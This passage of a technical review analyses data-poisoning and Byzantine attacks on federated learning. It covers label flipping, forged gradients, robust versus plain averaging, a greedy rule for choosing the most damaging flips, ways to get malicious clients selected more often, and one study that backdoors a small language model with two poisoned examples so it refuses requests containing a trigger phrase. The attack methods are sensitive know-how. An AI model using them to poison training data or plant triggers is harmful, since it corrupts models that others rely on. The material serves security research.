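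When the attacker sent gradients directly and contributed 1% of the batch, gradient ascent, the orthogonal gradient and "Little is Enough" each held the network at about 10% accuracy under plain averaging. When the attacker had to submit images instead, at the same share, gradient ascent and the orthogonal gradient at most slowed training slightly, while "Little is Enough" made three of the four training runs diverge. The experiments therefore show that poisoning 1% of the points can reduce a network to random accuracy, but the evidence comes from one attack, four runs and the simplest optimiser.

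With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, the poisoned images did far less damage. The best validation accuracy was 67.1% without an attack, reached after 4 passes through the data. It was 66.3% with 1% of "Little is Enough" images and 62.1% with 20%, the latter reached after 22 passes. Forged gradients still kept accuracy at about 10% under Adam, even at a share of 1%. Restricting the attacker to data therefore removed nearly all of the attack's effect under Adam, but little of it under the other optimiser. A vision transformer was also harder to damage than the convolutional network.

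Multi-Krum, a robust rule that averages the updates closest to their neighbours, didn't reliably keep the images out. Set to tolerate 10% malicious updates, it accepted more than 90% of the images built from "Little is Enough", and a 5% share of them drastically reduced accuracy. At that share, it accepted only about one in 5,000 of the images built from gradient ascent.

The attack also weakened as the limits on the images tightened, doing the most harm when pixels could take any value, less when pixel values had to be valid, and the least when every image had to stay close to a real one. The published abstract calls the 1% result a worst case, in large part because the attacker makes new images in every step. Over all 50 passes through the data, a 1% share would add up to about half as many poisoned images as the training set has images. Bouaziz and colleagues leave attackers who can craft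 poison only a limited number of times to future work.

Poisoning can succeed even when the images don't copy a gradient exactly, because the poisoner only has to push the model in a harmful direction. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* examines attempts to replace one set of training examples with another that produces the same gradients, and finds that current methods leave differences large enough for a verifier to detect.

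### Why fixed data are weaker than a live client

Having to choose its data before training further limits an attacker. In the stability bounds of the previous section, poisoning f of the n clients adds a term of order f/(n − f) to the model's sensitivity to a single honest example. Boudou and colleagues prove that if the f clients are instead Byzantine and make up at least a third of all clients, this term is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) under the same aggregation rule.

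| Attacker's clients out of 100 | Poisoned data, f/(n − f) | Byzantine, √(f/(n − 2f)) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 | 5.2 |

The table leaves out constant factors, but the proof's construction gives actual numbers for n = 100 and f = 40. The model is a single parameter, the learning rate is 1, and every valid example has a gradient between −1 and 1. Of the 60 honest clients, 30 hold only examples with gradient 1 and 30 hold only examples with gradient −1. Their average gradient is 0, so the model should stay where it is.

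The 40 Byzantine clients all send 2.06. The server looks for the 60 values with the smallest variance. The 60 honest values have a variance of 1, while the 40 Byzantine values and 20 honest values of 1 have a variance of only 0.25. The server picks the second group, whose average is 1.71, and the model moves by that amount in every step.

Suppose one example on one honest client is replaced, so that the client's gradient drops slightly below 1. The Byzantine clients can see all the messages, so they detect the change and start sending an enormous number instead. The rule discards these numbers and averages the honest clients' gradients, and the model hardly moves. Replacing that one example therefore makes the two training runs diverge by about 1.71 per step.

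Poisoned clients can't do this. They have no valid example with a gradient of 2.06, and they committed to their data before training, so they can't react to what other clients send. They can only choose data so that a small change makes the server switch to a different group of clients, as in the earlier example with three gradients. With 40 poisoned clients out of 100, Boudou and colleagues' upper limit on the drift is about 1.33 per step, whatever data the attacker chooses. The drift is also limited because, when the loss is convex and smooth, a small enough gradient step on the same data never moves two models further apart. This holds for poisoned data as well as honest data, but not necessarily for forged updates.

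This is consistent with the 2024 finding that both kinds of attacker cause optimisation error of the same order. That analysis concerns how accurately the server can estimate the right direction in each step, and the worst poisoned data distort the estimate as badly as forged updates do. A stability analysis compares two whole training runs, so its result also depends on whether the attacker can tell the runs apart.

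The gap between the Byzantine and data-poisoning attackers is real but hard to translate into lost accuracy. Boudou and colleagues construct data for which the error on new examples exceeds the training error by exactly the stability value divided by 4(n − f). The ratio between the two attackers is the same for these differences in error as for the stability values, but for n = 100 and f = 40 the differences are 240 times smaller. The proof also requires the attacker to control at least a third of the clients. In a numerical test with 15 clients, the Byzantine attack did more harm than the worst poisoned data for every number of attackers from one to seven. It remains unknown whether the gap is more than a constant factor when the attacker controls less than a third of the clients.

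A server could close this gap by making clients prove that their updates come from data they committed to in advance. Boudou and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs, which can show this without revealing the data. The proofs would limit a Byzantine client to poisoning its data, but they would not detect a false label.

### Plain averaging against false labels

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on the fact that a false label can change a gradient by only a limited amount. Let A be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient. A Byzantine client can make A arbitrarily large. For an attacker that changes only labels, the paper proves an upper bound on A in softmax regression that depends on the number of classes and the average image on each client.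 A also stayed bounded in the paper's experiments with neural networks.

*FairMean* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) later proved a similar limit for neural networks trained with the usual classification loss. Flipping a share b of a client's labels moves its gradient by at most √2·bΓ, where Γ bounds how strongly the parameters affect the class scores. If f of n equal-sized clients each flip that share, the plain average moves by at most √2·Γ·(f/n)·b. Since (f/n)·b is the global corruption rate ρ, the limit is the same whether a given number of flips is concentrated in a few clients or spread across many.

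A robust rule has a different weakness, in that its error grows with the differences between honest clients, even when the attacker does little. Suppose ten honest clients each hold images of a different digit, and a certain pixel is bright only in images of 3. Only the client with the 3s sends a non-zero gradient for the weight that connects this pixel to class 3. Plain averaging keeps a tenth of this gradient, but the median and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values both discard it, so the model never learns the connection.

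Peng and colleagues compare the rules when A is of the same order as the heterogeneity ζ. They prove that this condition holds for softmax regression when each honest client holds data from a different class. The error is the squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over training. In the table, s = f/n is the poisoned share of clients, and the last two columns use ζ = 1 and omit constants.

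| Aggregation rule | Order of the error | s = 10% | s = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | s²ζ² | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | s²ζ²/(1 − 2s)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA (discards the updates furthest from the average) | s²ζ²/(1 − 3s)² | 0.020 | 9.0 |
| Centred clipping (shortens distant updates) | sζ² | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lower limit for any rule | s²ζ² | 0.010 | 0.09 |

The lower limit again comes from two situations that the server can't distinguish, but here false labels alone create them. The limit therefore applies to label flippers, whom the 2024 lower limit did not cover. It contains s² where the 2024 formula has f/n because the definitions of ζ differ. Peng and colleagues define ζ as the largest distance of any honest client from the average. The 2024 definition averages the squared distances, so a few honest clients can be very far from the average, and attackers can pose as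 them.

Averaging is thus "order-optimal", meaning that no rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. But that factor is large, because averaging's guaranteed error, 15s²A², is about 120 times the proved minimum when A equals ζ. The comparison also uses upper limits for the robust rules, which may overstate their real error. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which rule is better.

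### Ten clients, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They poisoned one client in ten. It changed each label l either to 9 − l or, in a dynamic version, to the label the current model gave the lowest probability. The other rules compared were the trimmed mean, FABA, centred clipping and LFighter. LFighter is designed for label flipping; it groups the gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

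When each client held a single class, plain averaging was the most accurate rule in all three tasks and under both attacks. It was generally still the most accurate with two or three poisoned clients. No rule matched the accuracy of training without an attack, which was to be expected because the poisoned client held all the training images of one class. Even a server that identified and excluded that client would have had no images to learn the class from.

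When the clients' data came from the same distribution, averaging lost its advantage. In softmax regression, it was clearly less accurate than every other rule. The honest gradients then lie close together, so the poisoned client stands out and a robust rule loses little by removing it. For the neural networks, nearly all the rules came close to the accuracy without an attack.

A larger set of runs with the small network on MNIST varied how much the clients differed and what share of its labels the poisoned client flipped. This share, the local flip budget b, ranged from 0 to 100%, while write access stayed at k = 10%. Each cell gives the accuracy of plain averaging, then that of the best of the other four rules.

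| Dirichlet α (lower = clients differ more) | b = 0 | b = 40% | b = 80% | b = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4 / 94.3 | 94.4 / 94.6 | 94.3 / 94.4 | 94.2 / 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 94.1 / 94.0 | 94.2 / 92.7 | 92.8 / 94.3 | 83.3 / 94.5 |
| 0.03 | 94.3 / 93.0 | 93.9 / 92.7 | 91.6 / 86.8 | 83.1 / 94.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.6 / 91.6 | 94.2 / 91.4 | 88.3 / 87.5 | 85.1 / 82.8 |

Averaging was best in 21 of the 36 combinations in the full grid. When α was 0.01, it was best at every flip budget. When α was 5, it was best only without flips, where the differences between rules are too small to matter. The second number in each cell makes the robust rules look better than they would in practice, because a server has to choose its rule without knowing which will do best. At α = 0.01 with no flips, the trimmed mean reached only 80.1%, more than 14 points below averaging.

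Harm did not grow in proportion to the flip budget. At α = 0.1, raising b from 0 to 80% lowered accuracy under averaging by 1.3 points, and raising it from 80% to 100% lowered it by another 9.5. LFighter reached its highest accuracy, 94.5%, at b = 100%. A client whose labels are all wrong does serious damage under averaging, but it can be the easiest to find if honest clients aren't too different from one another.

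Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when clients' data differ enough, or when the disturbance from false labels is comparable to those differences. This advice applies only if the attacker can't forge updates, because a single Byzantine client can move an average to any value. Their poisoned client also followed simple flipping rules. An attacker that uses the model's gradients to pick the most damaging labels, like the one El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study, is a harder test.

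### Networks without a server

In decentralised training, clients exchange models directly with their neighbours and no server sees all the updates. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to this case. Each client takes a weighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models, with weights chosen so that every client has the same total influence. The lasting error is then of order (f/n)²A², as it is with a server, and does not depend on which clients are connected.

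The error of robust rules, by contrast, depends on the highest poisoned share in any honest client's neighbourhood. Suppose nine honest clients form a line and one poisoned client is connected to all of them. The poisoned share of the whole network is 10%, but a client at the end of the line receives only its own model, one honest neighbour's and the poisoned one, so its local share is a third. Because the error grows with the square of the share, the formula for the best robust rules gives a value about 11 times as large as the formula for the weighted average, ignoring constants. A well-connected position can therefore help an attacker with a single client a lot if the other clients use robust rules, but it gives no long-run advantage if they average.

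When clients held different classes, experiments on this network agreed with the theory. The weighted average was the most accurate rule both for softmax regression on MNIST and for a larger neural network on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. It was also the most accurate when clients were connected in a line and the poisoned client, in the middle, separated the honest clients into two groups. When clients had similar data, some robust rules did better than averaging on the first client network, as they can with a server.

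### When a server favours struggling clients

A model can work well on average but badly for a few clients. Some training methods therefore give more weight to clients with a high loss, but false labels also raise a client's loss, so these methods can amplify the poisoning. The FairMean method of Zheng and colleagues limits this effect by multiplying each client's gradient by 1 + κz/(z + τ), where z is the client's loss. The weight rises with the loss but never exceeds 1 + κ, and τ sets how quickly it rises. The attack's contribution to the error bound still grows with the square of the poisoned share, as under plain averaging.

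Zheng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients whose data differed strongly, two of them poisoned. The accuracies below are for an attack in which the poisoned clients changed each label l to 9 − l. They include the average over the honest clients and the lowest accuracy of any honest client.

| Method | Average, no attack | Worst client, no attack | Average, attack | Worst client, attack |
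|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.5 | 54.6 | 60.0 | 33.0 |
| FairMean | 70.2 | 55.9 | 61.4 | 51.0 |
| Loss-based weights with trimmed mean | 67.9 | 57.2 | 34.3 | 8.7 |

Although plain averaging is order-optimal, it still lost 11.5 points on average and 21.6 for the worst-served client. FairMean prevented most of the loss for the worst-served client. The trimmed mean did worst by far under attack, which fits the earlier finding that trimming removes unusual honest clients along with poisoned ones.

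## An experiment that varied write access and flip budget separately

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi let the attacker use the current state of the model to choose the examples whose labels mattered most, which the poisoned clients in Peng and colleagues' experiments did not try to do. They also varied write access k and the local flip budget b independently, so they could compare attackers that flip the same number of labels but choose them from pools of different sizes. At the same global corruption rate, wide access with a small flip budget did more harm than narrow access with a large one.

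The paper has changed since it first appeared in February 2025. Its May 2025 version tests logistic regression under plain averaging, and the attacker chooses new flips once per epoch (one pass through the training data). The current version adds a small neural network and two robust aggregation rules, and the attacker chooses new flips at every training step.

### One round of the attack

Each round of the current version runs as follows:

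1. The training procedure draws a batch of correctly labelled examples.
2. The attacker gets write access to a random share k of the batch.
3. It reads the model's parameters and gradients, then changes the labels of at most a share b of the examples it can reach.
4. The model takes one step on the whole batch, false labels included. The next round starts again from correct labels.

### The value of a single flip

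Logistic regression with two classes, 0 and 1, shows how the attacker chooses which labels to flip. It is softmax regression with a single list of weights. The model uses these weights to turn the features x into one number, the logit, and then converts the logit into a probability p that the label is 1. The gradient for one example is (p − y)x, where y is the label, so changing y from 1 to 0 adds x to the gradient, and changing it from 0 to 1 subtracts x.

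Let Δ be the direction of an honest step, which is the negative of the gradient on correctly labelled data. The attacker wants the actual step to agree with Δ as little as possible, so it minimises the inner product of the poisoned gradient and the honest one. (The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ multiplies u and v entry by entry and adds the results.) For a small learning rate, this inner product determines how fast the loss on the honest data falls. If it reaches zero, training stalls, and if it turns negative, the loss rises.

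The attacker can influence only one part of that inner product, the sum of sᵢyᵢ over the examples it can reach, where sᵢ = ⟨Δ, xᵢ⟩. Flipping a 1 to a 0 lowers the sum by sᵢ. Flipping a 0 to a 1 lowers it by −sᵢ. Both cases fit one formula for the gain from a flip:

vᵢ = (2yᵢ − 1)·sᵢ.

The greedy rule flips the labels of reachable examples in descending order of gain until the budget runs out or no remaining gain is positive.

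An honest step changes the logit of example i in proportion to sᵢ, so the gain vᵢ measures how quickly that step would move the model towards the right answer on that example. The attacker flips the labels of the examples that honest training is about to improve fastest.

Suppose there are two features, Δ = (1, −2), and the attacker can reach four examples.

| Example | Features | Label | s | Gain from flipping |
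|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 2) | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| C | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D | (5, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With a budget of two flips, the attacker should choose B and D, for a total gain of 7. Flipping C would help the honest training. The rule as worded in the May 2025 version's proof instead takes the examples with the smallest s, which would select B and A for a total gain of only 5. The optimality argument therefore works only if the examples are ranked by gain.

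With more than two classes, Δ has a part Δ_c for the weights of each class c, and changing a label from y to c gains the attacker ⟨x, Δ_y⟩ − ⟨x, Δ_c⟩. The best false label is the class whose logit the honest step would raise least, or lower most. The attacker finds this label for each reachable example, then sorts the examples as before.

The May 2025 version also includes a targeted variant, which steers training towards a model chosen in advance, such as one that classifies each digit as the next one. The same calculation works if Δ is the direction from the target parameters to the current ones.

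### Optimal for one round

Averaging adds up the examples' gradients, so while the parameters stay fixed, the effect of one flip doesn't depend on which other labels the attacker flips. The best set of 50 flips is therefore the 50 with the largest positive gains.

This argument does not hold for a median. Suppose three clients report 1, 2 and 6 for one parameter. Lowering the 6 to 3 reduces the average by 1 but leaves the median at 2. How much a flip helps the attack then depends on which client ends up in the middle, which in turn depends on the other flips.

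For neural networks, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi treat the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the features x and apply the same rule to the last layer. Within one averaged step, the effects of flips still add up exactly in every layer. But the rule counts only their effect on the last layer's weights, so it may overlook a flip that does most of its damage in earlier layers.

Even for logistic regression, choosing the most harmful flips in each round may not produce the most harmful attack over a whole run. An attacker might do less harm now to move the model to a point where later flips do more. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats this as a control problem, in which each change to the data also affects the model the attacker will face later. The attacker in that paper has to plan without knowing future examples.

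An attacker may gain little from planning ahead. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) finds that well-calibrated greedy attacks can do as much harm as attacks planned with knowledge of the whole stream of incoming data. Its exact results are for linear regression, where labels are numbers on a continuous scale, so they don't establish this for an attacker who must pick labels from a fixed list of classes. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi leave the search for the best attack over a whole run to future work.

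### Accuracy under attack

The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, with logistic regression and a two-layer network. Training lasts 200 epochs, and the results are averages over six runs with different random seeds. The global corruption rate ρ = kb ranges from 5% to 45% in the comparisons with other attacks.

Selected flips lowered accuracy more than random flips at similar budgets, but the advantage can shrink when the features have not been normalised (rescaled to a common range). The inner product ⟨Δ, x⟩ grows with the length of x as well as with its alignment to Δ, so a few examples with very large feature values can dominate the ranking. The greedy rule still selects the flips with the largest gain in that case, so a smaller advantage suggests that the gain is an imperfect predictor of lost accuracy.

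A heat map for logistic regression on two MNIST digits shows the separate effects of write access, k, and local flip budget, b. The two axes are k and b, and the colour of each cell shows the resulting accuracy. This is the main experimental evidence that write access helps the attacker more than flips do.

The largest accuracy losses come from the May 2025 version, which used unnormalised inputs. Flipping 0.1% of the labels lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and flipping 25% brought it close to random guessing. With ten classes, a corruption rate of 5% lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points.

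Those inputs may explain part of the damage. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a typical MNIST image has a squared length of more than five million. That version used a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64, so a single false label could move its own image's logit by almost 90 in one step. A logit of 5 corresponds to a confidence above 99%. If pixels were rescaled to between 0 and 1, the same step would be about 65,000 times smaller. The 6-point loss is therefore a poor guide to the effect of 0.1% false labels in a system that normalises its inputs, as most do.

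### Robust rules and the length of the updates

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi designed the greedy rule for averaging, but they also tested it against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. There it did nearly as much harm as "Little is Enough", the attack that forges gradients. In their version of that attack, the forged value for each parameter lies three standard deviations from the honest average, in the direction that hinders training.

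This comparison is a demanding test of label flipping against the median. Once a forged value lies beyond all the honest ones, moving it further out doesn't change the median, so in a small federation three standard deviations is already near the limit of what forging can achieve in that direction. A label flipper that comes close to this limit loses little by being unable to forge. The result is still only an observation about these models and data sets, because the proof doesn't cover the median or the trimmed mean.

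A server might try to detect false labels from the length of the updates they produce. The next table gives the ratio of the attacker's average gradient length to that of the honest clients, on normalised data with ten classes.

| | Logistic regression | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.005 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 1.028 | 1.019 |

With differences this small, a defence that shortens or rejects unusually long updates would have little effect on the attacker. A server that compares the directions of updates could still distinguish two gradients that have the same length but point in opposite directions. The ratios only compare lengths, so they don't show whether the attack would escape that kind of check.

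### Why a larger pool makes each flip worth more

With wide access, an attacker can skip labels that matter little. For example, an attacker might have ten flips in a batch of 1,000, so ρ = 1%, with gains that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Most gains are then small, and a few are several times the average.

The attacker flips ten labels in every case. With k = 1%, it can reach only ten examples and flips them all, for an expected total gain of 10. With k = 10%, it chooses the best ten of 100, and the expected total rises to about 33. With k = 100%, it chooses the best ten from the whole batch, and the expected total reaches about 56.

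These totals follow from a standard formula, in which the j-th largest of N exponential values has an expected size of 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N. The largest of ten values is 2.9 on average, and the largest of 1,000 is 7.5. The top ten add up to roughly 10·(1 + ln(1/b)), so every tenfold increase in access, at the same number of flips, adds about 2.3 to the average gain of a flip.

How much the attacker benefits depends on how unequal the gains are. The table adds a uniform distribution, where every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, where very large values are much more common than in the exponential case. All three are illustrations, not measurements from training.

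| Write access k | Local flip budget b | Uniform on [0, 1] | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 5.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | 9.5 | 33 | 31 |
| 100% | 1% | 9.9 | 56 | 99 |

When the gains are uniformly distributed, the benefit levels off near a factor of two, because no flip can be worth more than 1 and the average is 0.5. Raising k to 10% provides nearly all of that benefit. Under the Pareto distribution, the attacker keeps finding much better flips as the pool grows.

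Doubling k and doubling b have the same effect on ρ, but doubling k does more harm, whatever the distribution. At a fixed b, doubling k doubles the number of flips and leaves their average gain unchanged, so the total harm in the round doubles. At a fixed k, doubling b adds only flips that ranked below those already chosen, so the harm less than doubles. In the exponential case, raising b from 10% to 20% multiplies the harm by 1.58, and raising it from 50% to 100% multiplies the harm by only 1.18.

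When some flips do more harm than others, wide access must do more harm to a single averaged step than narrow access with the same number of flips. This follows from arithmetic, but an experiment is needed to measure the difference and to find out whether it lasts through 200 epochs of training, in which honest examples keep correcting the model.

An attacker that flips at random gains nothing from a larger pool. In the exponential case, its expected total is 10 at every level of write access.

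### Random and selected poison in other experiments

Random flips should therefore do harm in proportion to ρ, however the attacker divides them among clients. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) reports results that fit this. Ten clients with differing data fine-tuned the last layer of an image model already trained to recognise sketches, under plain averaging. Malicious clients relabelled drawings of one class as another. The amount of poisoned data that reached the average explained the damage better than the nominal share of malicious clients did. Label flipping became effective only when the attacker had relabelled most of the drawings in the chosen class.

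Most of the evidence on selection comes from backdoor attacks, where the attacker chooses which examples carry the trigger. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, favouring examples that the model tended to forget during training. The backdoor worked on 92.3% of test inputs, compared with 87.1% when examples were chosen at random. The gain was modest, but random selection already worked so often that there was little room for improvement.

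Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, varied the size of the pool itself. They fine-tuned a small language model on 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones, which taught it to refuse any request containing a certain phrase. The two poisoned examples came from a pool of either 900 or 50,000 instructions. The researchers compared three ways of choosing them:

| Method of choice | Success, pool of 900 | Success, pool of 50,000 |
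|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on the results of earlier fine-tuning runs | 60% | 68% |
| TRAK, which estimates each example's influence from gradients | 36% | 16% |
| Best of many random pairs | about 44% | about 44% |

The larger pool helped only the attacker with a good predictor. Random search gained nothing because it already had more pairs available than it could test. TRAK did worse because a larger pool contains more examples whose influence it overestimates, and these rise to the top of its ranking.

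Muhamed and colleagues also found that the effects of poisoned examples don't simply add up over a training run. In a larger language model, a set built one example at a time had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that did best individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the best single example reached 0%. The greedy rule for labels avoids this problem within a round because the gradients of a single step do add up, but an attacker that must choose all its flips before training begins can't rely on that.

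### How far the heat map can be trusted

On a grid of k and b, moving along either axis changes the number of flips. At b = 50%, going from k = 10% to k = 20% raises ρ from 5% to 10%, and accuracy would fall even if access as such made no difference. A fair comparison follows a curve along which kb stays constant. For ρ = 10%, it would include these cells:

| Write access k | Local flip budget b | Reachable examples in a batch of 1,000 | Maximum flips |
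|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 50% | 20% | 500 | 100 |
| 100% | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

Even on such a curve, the number of flips may differ, because b is an upper limit. In the two-class case, some reachable labels already have the value the attacker wants. If 30% of them do, the attacker in the top row makes only 70 useful flips, while the one in the bottom row can still make all 100. Part of the apparent benefit of access would then come from more false labels. Plotting accuracy against the number of labels actually changed would separate the two effects.

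Random variation between runs also limits how small a difference the results can show. In the May 2025 version, the standard deviation of accuracy under attack was around 2 percentage points with two classes and 10 points with ten classes. Averages over six runs therefore have standard errors of about 0.8 and 4 points. The two-digit heat map can show fairly small differences, but a similar map for ten classes could not.

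A more serious limitation is that the experiment redraws the attacker's examples at random in each of its 200 epochs. With k = 1%, the attacker reaches about 87% of the training set at some point. Few real attackers would have access like that. A dishonest employee at one hospital can alter the same records throughout, so the model trains on the same false labels in every epoch. It is hard to predict whether a fixed set would make the advantage of wide access larger or smaller. The attacker with narrow access would lose the variety that redrawing provides, but consistent false labels might be easier for the model to learn.

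The attacker's selection also depends on how well it can estimate each flip's gain. In these experiments it knows every gain exactly, because it sees the parameters and the gradient on clean data. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without this view could train a substitute model on the data it controls, though they expect the attack to be weaker. In the exponential illustration, if the true gain rises linearly with the attacker's estimate and the two have a correlation of 0.5, choosing ten flips from the whole batch would yield about 33 instead of 56. Wide access might help such an attacker in two ways, by giving it more flips to choose from and more data for training the substitute.

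Finally, all the clients drew their data from the same distribution. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi regard this as the harder case for an attacker, because differences between honest clients make robust rules less reliable. That argument doesn't apply to plain averaging, which can withstand label flipping better than robust rules when clients differ strongly. Differences between clients would probably also matter because an attacker confined to a client that holds only images of one digit has a pool that is small and lacks variety.

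### Two rankings that answer different questions

This result is compatible with the 2024 conclusion of Farhadkhani and colleagues that fully poisoned clients are the greater threat, because that conclusion concerns federations whose clients' data differ widely. Their error bound gives the opposite ranking when clients are alike, as they were by design in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiments. For the kind of data in the heat map, both papers rank the attacker with the wider reach as more harmful.

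They do so for different reasons. In the 2024 analysis, thinly spread corruption does more harm because the server's trimming fails to remove it. Plain averaging trims nothing, so the attacker gains nothing by hiding the corruption, and wide access helps only because it lets the attacker choose better flips.

An experiment with random flips would separate these explanations, because spreading such flips thinly across clients should not help the attacker under averaging but should still help under a trimmed mean when the clients are similar. The tests of the greedy rule against the median and the trimmed mean cannot separate them, because both advantages may contribute to those results.

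The papers also restrict the attacker differently. In the 2024 comparison, an attacker that corrupts 5% of the examples on every client can't exceed 5% on any of them. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi apply the budget to all reachable examples together. In the federation of 1,000 clients with 1,000 examples each, an attacker with k = 100% and b = 1% can flip ten labels on every client or every label on ten clients. An attacker with write access to only those ten clients is limited to the second option.

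Wide access in this sense never hurts an attacker that uses it well, because the attacker can always make the same flips it would have made with narrower access. This holds for any aggregation rule and however much the clients differ. Differences between clients change only the best way to use the access. If the best attack concentrates the flips in a few clients that would pass for unusual honest ones, an attacker with access to all 1,000 clients has far more to choose from.

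## Simulated federations: how many clients are poisoned, how heavily and when

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi gave their attacker a random share of every batch. In a federation, an attacker usually gains access to whole clients, and the false labels on those clients matter only in rounds when the server picks them. Simulations can reproduce this by dividing a standard data set among imaginary clients, poisoning some of them and testing the finished model. In most such experiments, poisoning more clients does more harm, but very few can show whether the same number of flips would do more harm if concentrated on fewer clients or spread across more.

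### Fifty clients, five in each round

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at random among 50 clients, giving each client about 100 images from each of the ten classes. The server picked five clients per round for 200 rounds and averaged their models. In one version of the attack, malicious clients relabelled every dog as a cat and left their other labels alone. The table gives the loss in recall (the share of dog images that the model labels as dogs), averaged over ten runs.

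| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labels flipped, ρ | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Dog recall lost, in points | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |

Since dogs make up a tenth of each client's data, the local flip budget b was about 10% and ρ was a tenth of the malicious share throughout. Harm grew faster than the number of flips. Flipping 4% of labels did almost nine times as much damage as flipping 1%, and at that level the model no longer recognised any dogs.

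Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Losing 69 points of recall in one class out of ten would normally lower accuracy by 6.9 points, but a model that labels more animals as cats also labels more of the real cats correctly. An operator who monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss such an attack, especially in a system with a hundred classes.

The damage also depended on the data and on the pair of classes. With 30% of clients malicious, dog recall fell to 19.7%, while recall for coats relabelled as shirts in Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) fell only to 58.2%. The attack did not always do the most harm to classes that the clean model already confused. Relabelling aeroplanes as birds often did more harm than relabelling dogs as cats, even though the clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 aeroplanes for birds. An attacker who can't see the model would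 therefore find it hard to choose the best pair in advance.

### Early poisoning fades, late poisoning depends on who takes part

Tolpegin and colleagues also limited malicious clients to part of the training. When these clients took part only before round 75, recall dropped during those rounds but then recovered, and the final model was about as good as one trained without an attack. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed an extra 50 to 100 rounds to recover.

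When the malicious clients took part only from round 75 onwards, recall swung from round to round. It could fall by 40 to 60 points when a round included three or four more malicious clients than the one before, and rise by as much when they left. The next table compares final recall in runs with and without any malicious clients in the last round.

| Labels flipped | Malicious client in last round | None in last round |
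|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane to bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Automobile to truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Dog to cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Trouser to dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Coat to shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

If five of 50 clients are malicious and each round selects five clients at random, the last round includes at least one malicious client 42% of the time, so the attacker's success depends a lot on luck.

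An attacker can get its clients selected more often by making them available more often. Google's keyboard training, for example, uses phones only while they are charging and on Wi-Fi, so an attacker can keep its phones plugged in during the day, when most honest phones are in use. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by setting the probability that each place in a round goes to a malicious client. At 90%, five malicious clients, a tenth of the total, fill an average of 4.5 of the five places. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, increasing their availability in this way lowered the targeted class's recall by more than 20 points, averaged over the last 125 rounds. With fewer malicious clients it made little difference, because one or two clients can't fill five places.

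The swings are due in large part to the small number of clients per round. If 10% of clients are malicious and the server picks five, the malicious share of a round typically differs from 10% by about 13 percentage points. If it picks 1,000 from a very large population, the typical difference is about one point. Swings would therefore be much smaller in a production system with large rounds, although the effect of early poison could still fade once honest clients took over.

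Early-only poisoning also requires the malicious clients to leave. The effect of a one-time attack on a client's stored labels doesn't fade this way if the client stays in the federation, so the attacker can get the timing advantage of a late attack without further effort.

### Organisations that share an intrusion detector

Companies can use federated learning to train a shared detector for malicious network traffic. A flipped label usually marks an attack as harmless. In *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2024) found that such flips can significantly reduce a detector's performance, especially when they target particular network attacks, and that the effect depends on the poisoning parameters and the data. Their *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the effects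 range from severe to highly mitigated, and that defence is not straightforward when clients' data differ.

Organisations don't all face the same kinds of intrusion, so poisoning one client can be enough. If only one company has recorded a certain kind, relabelling its examples leaves no correctly labelled examples of that kind in training.

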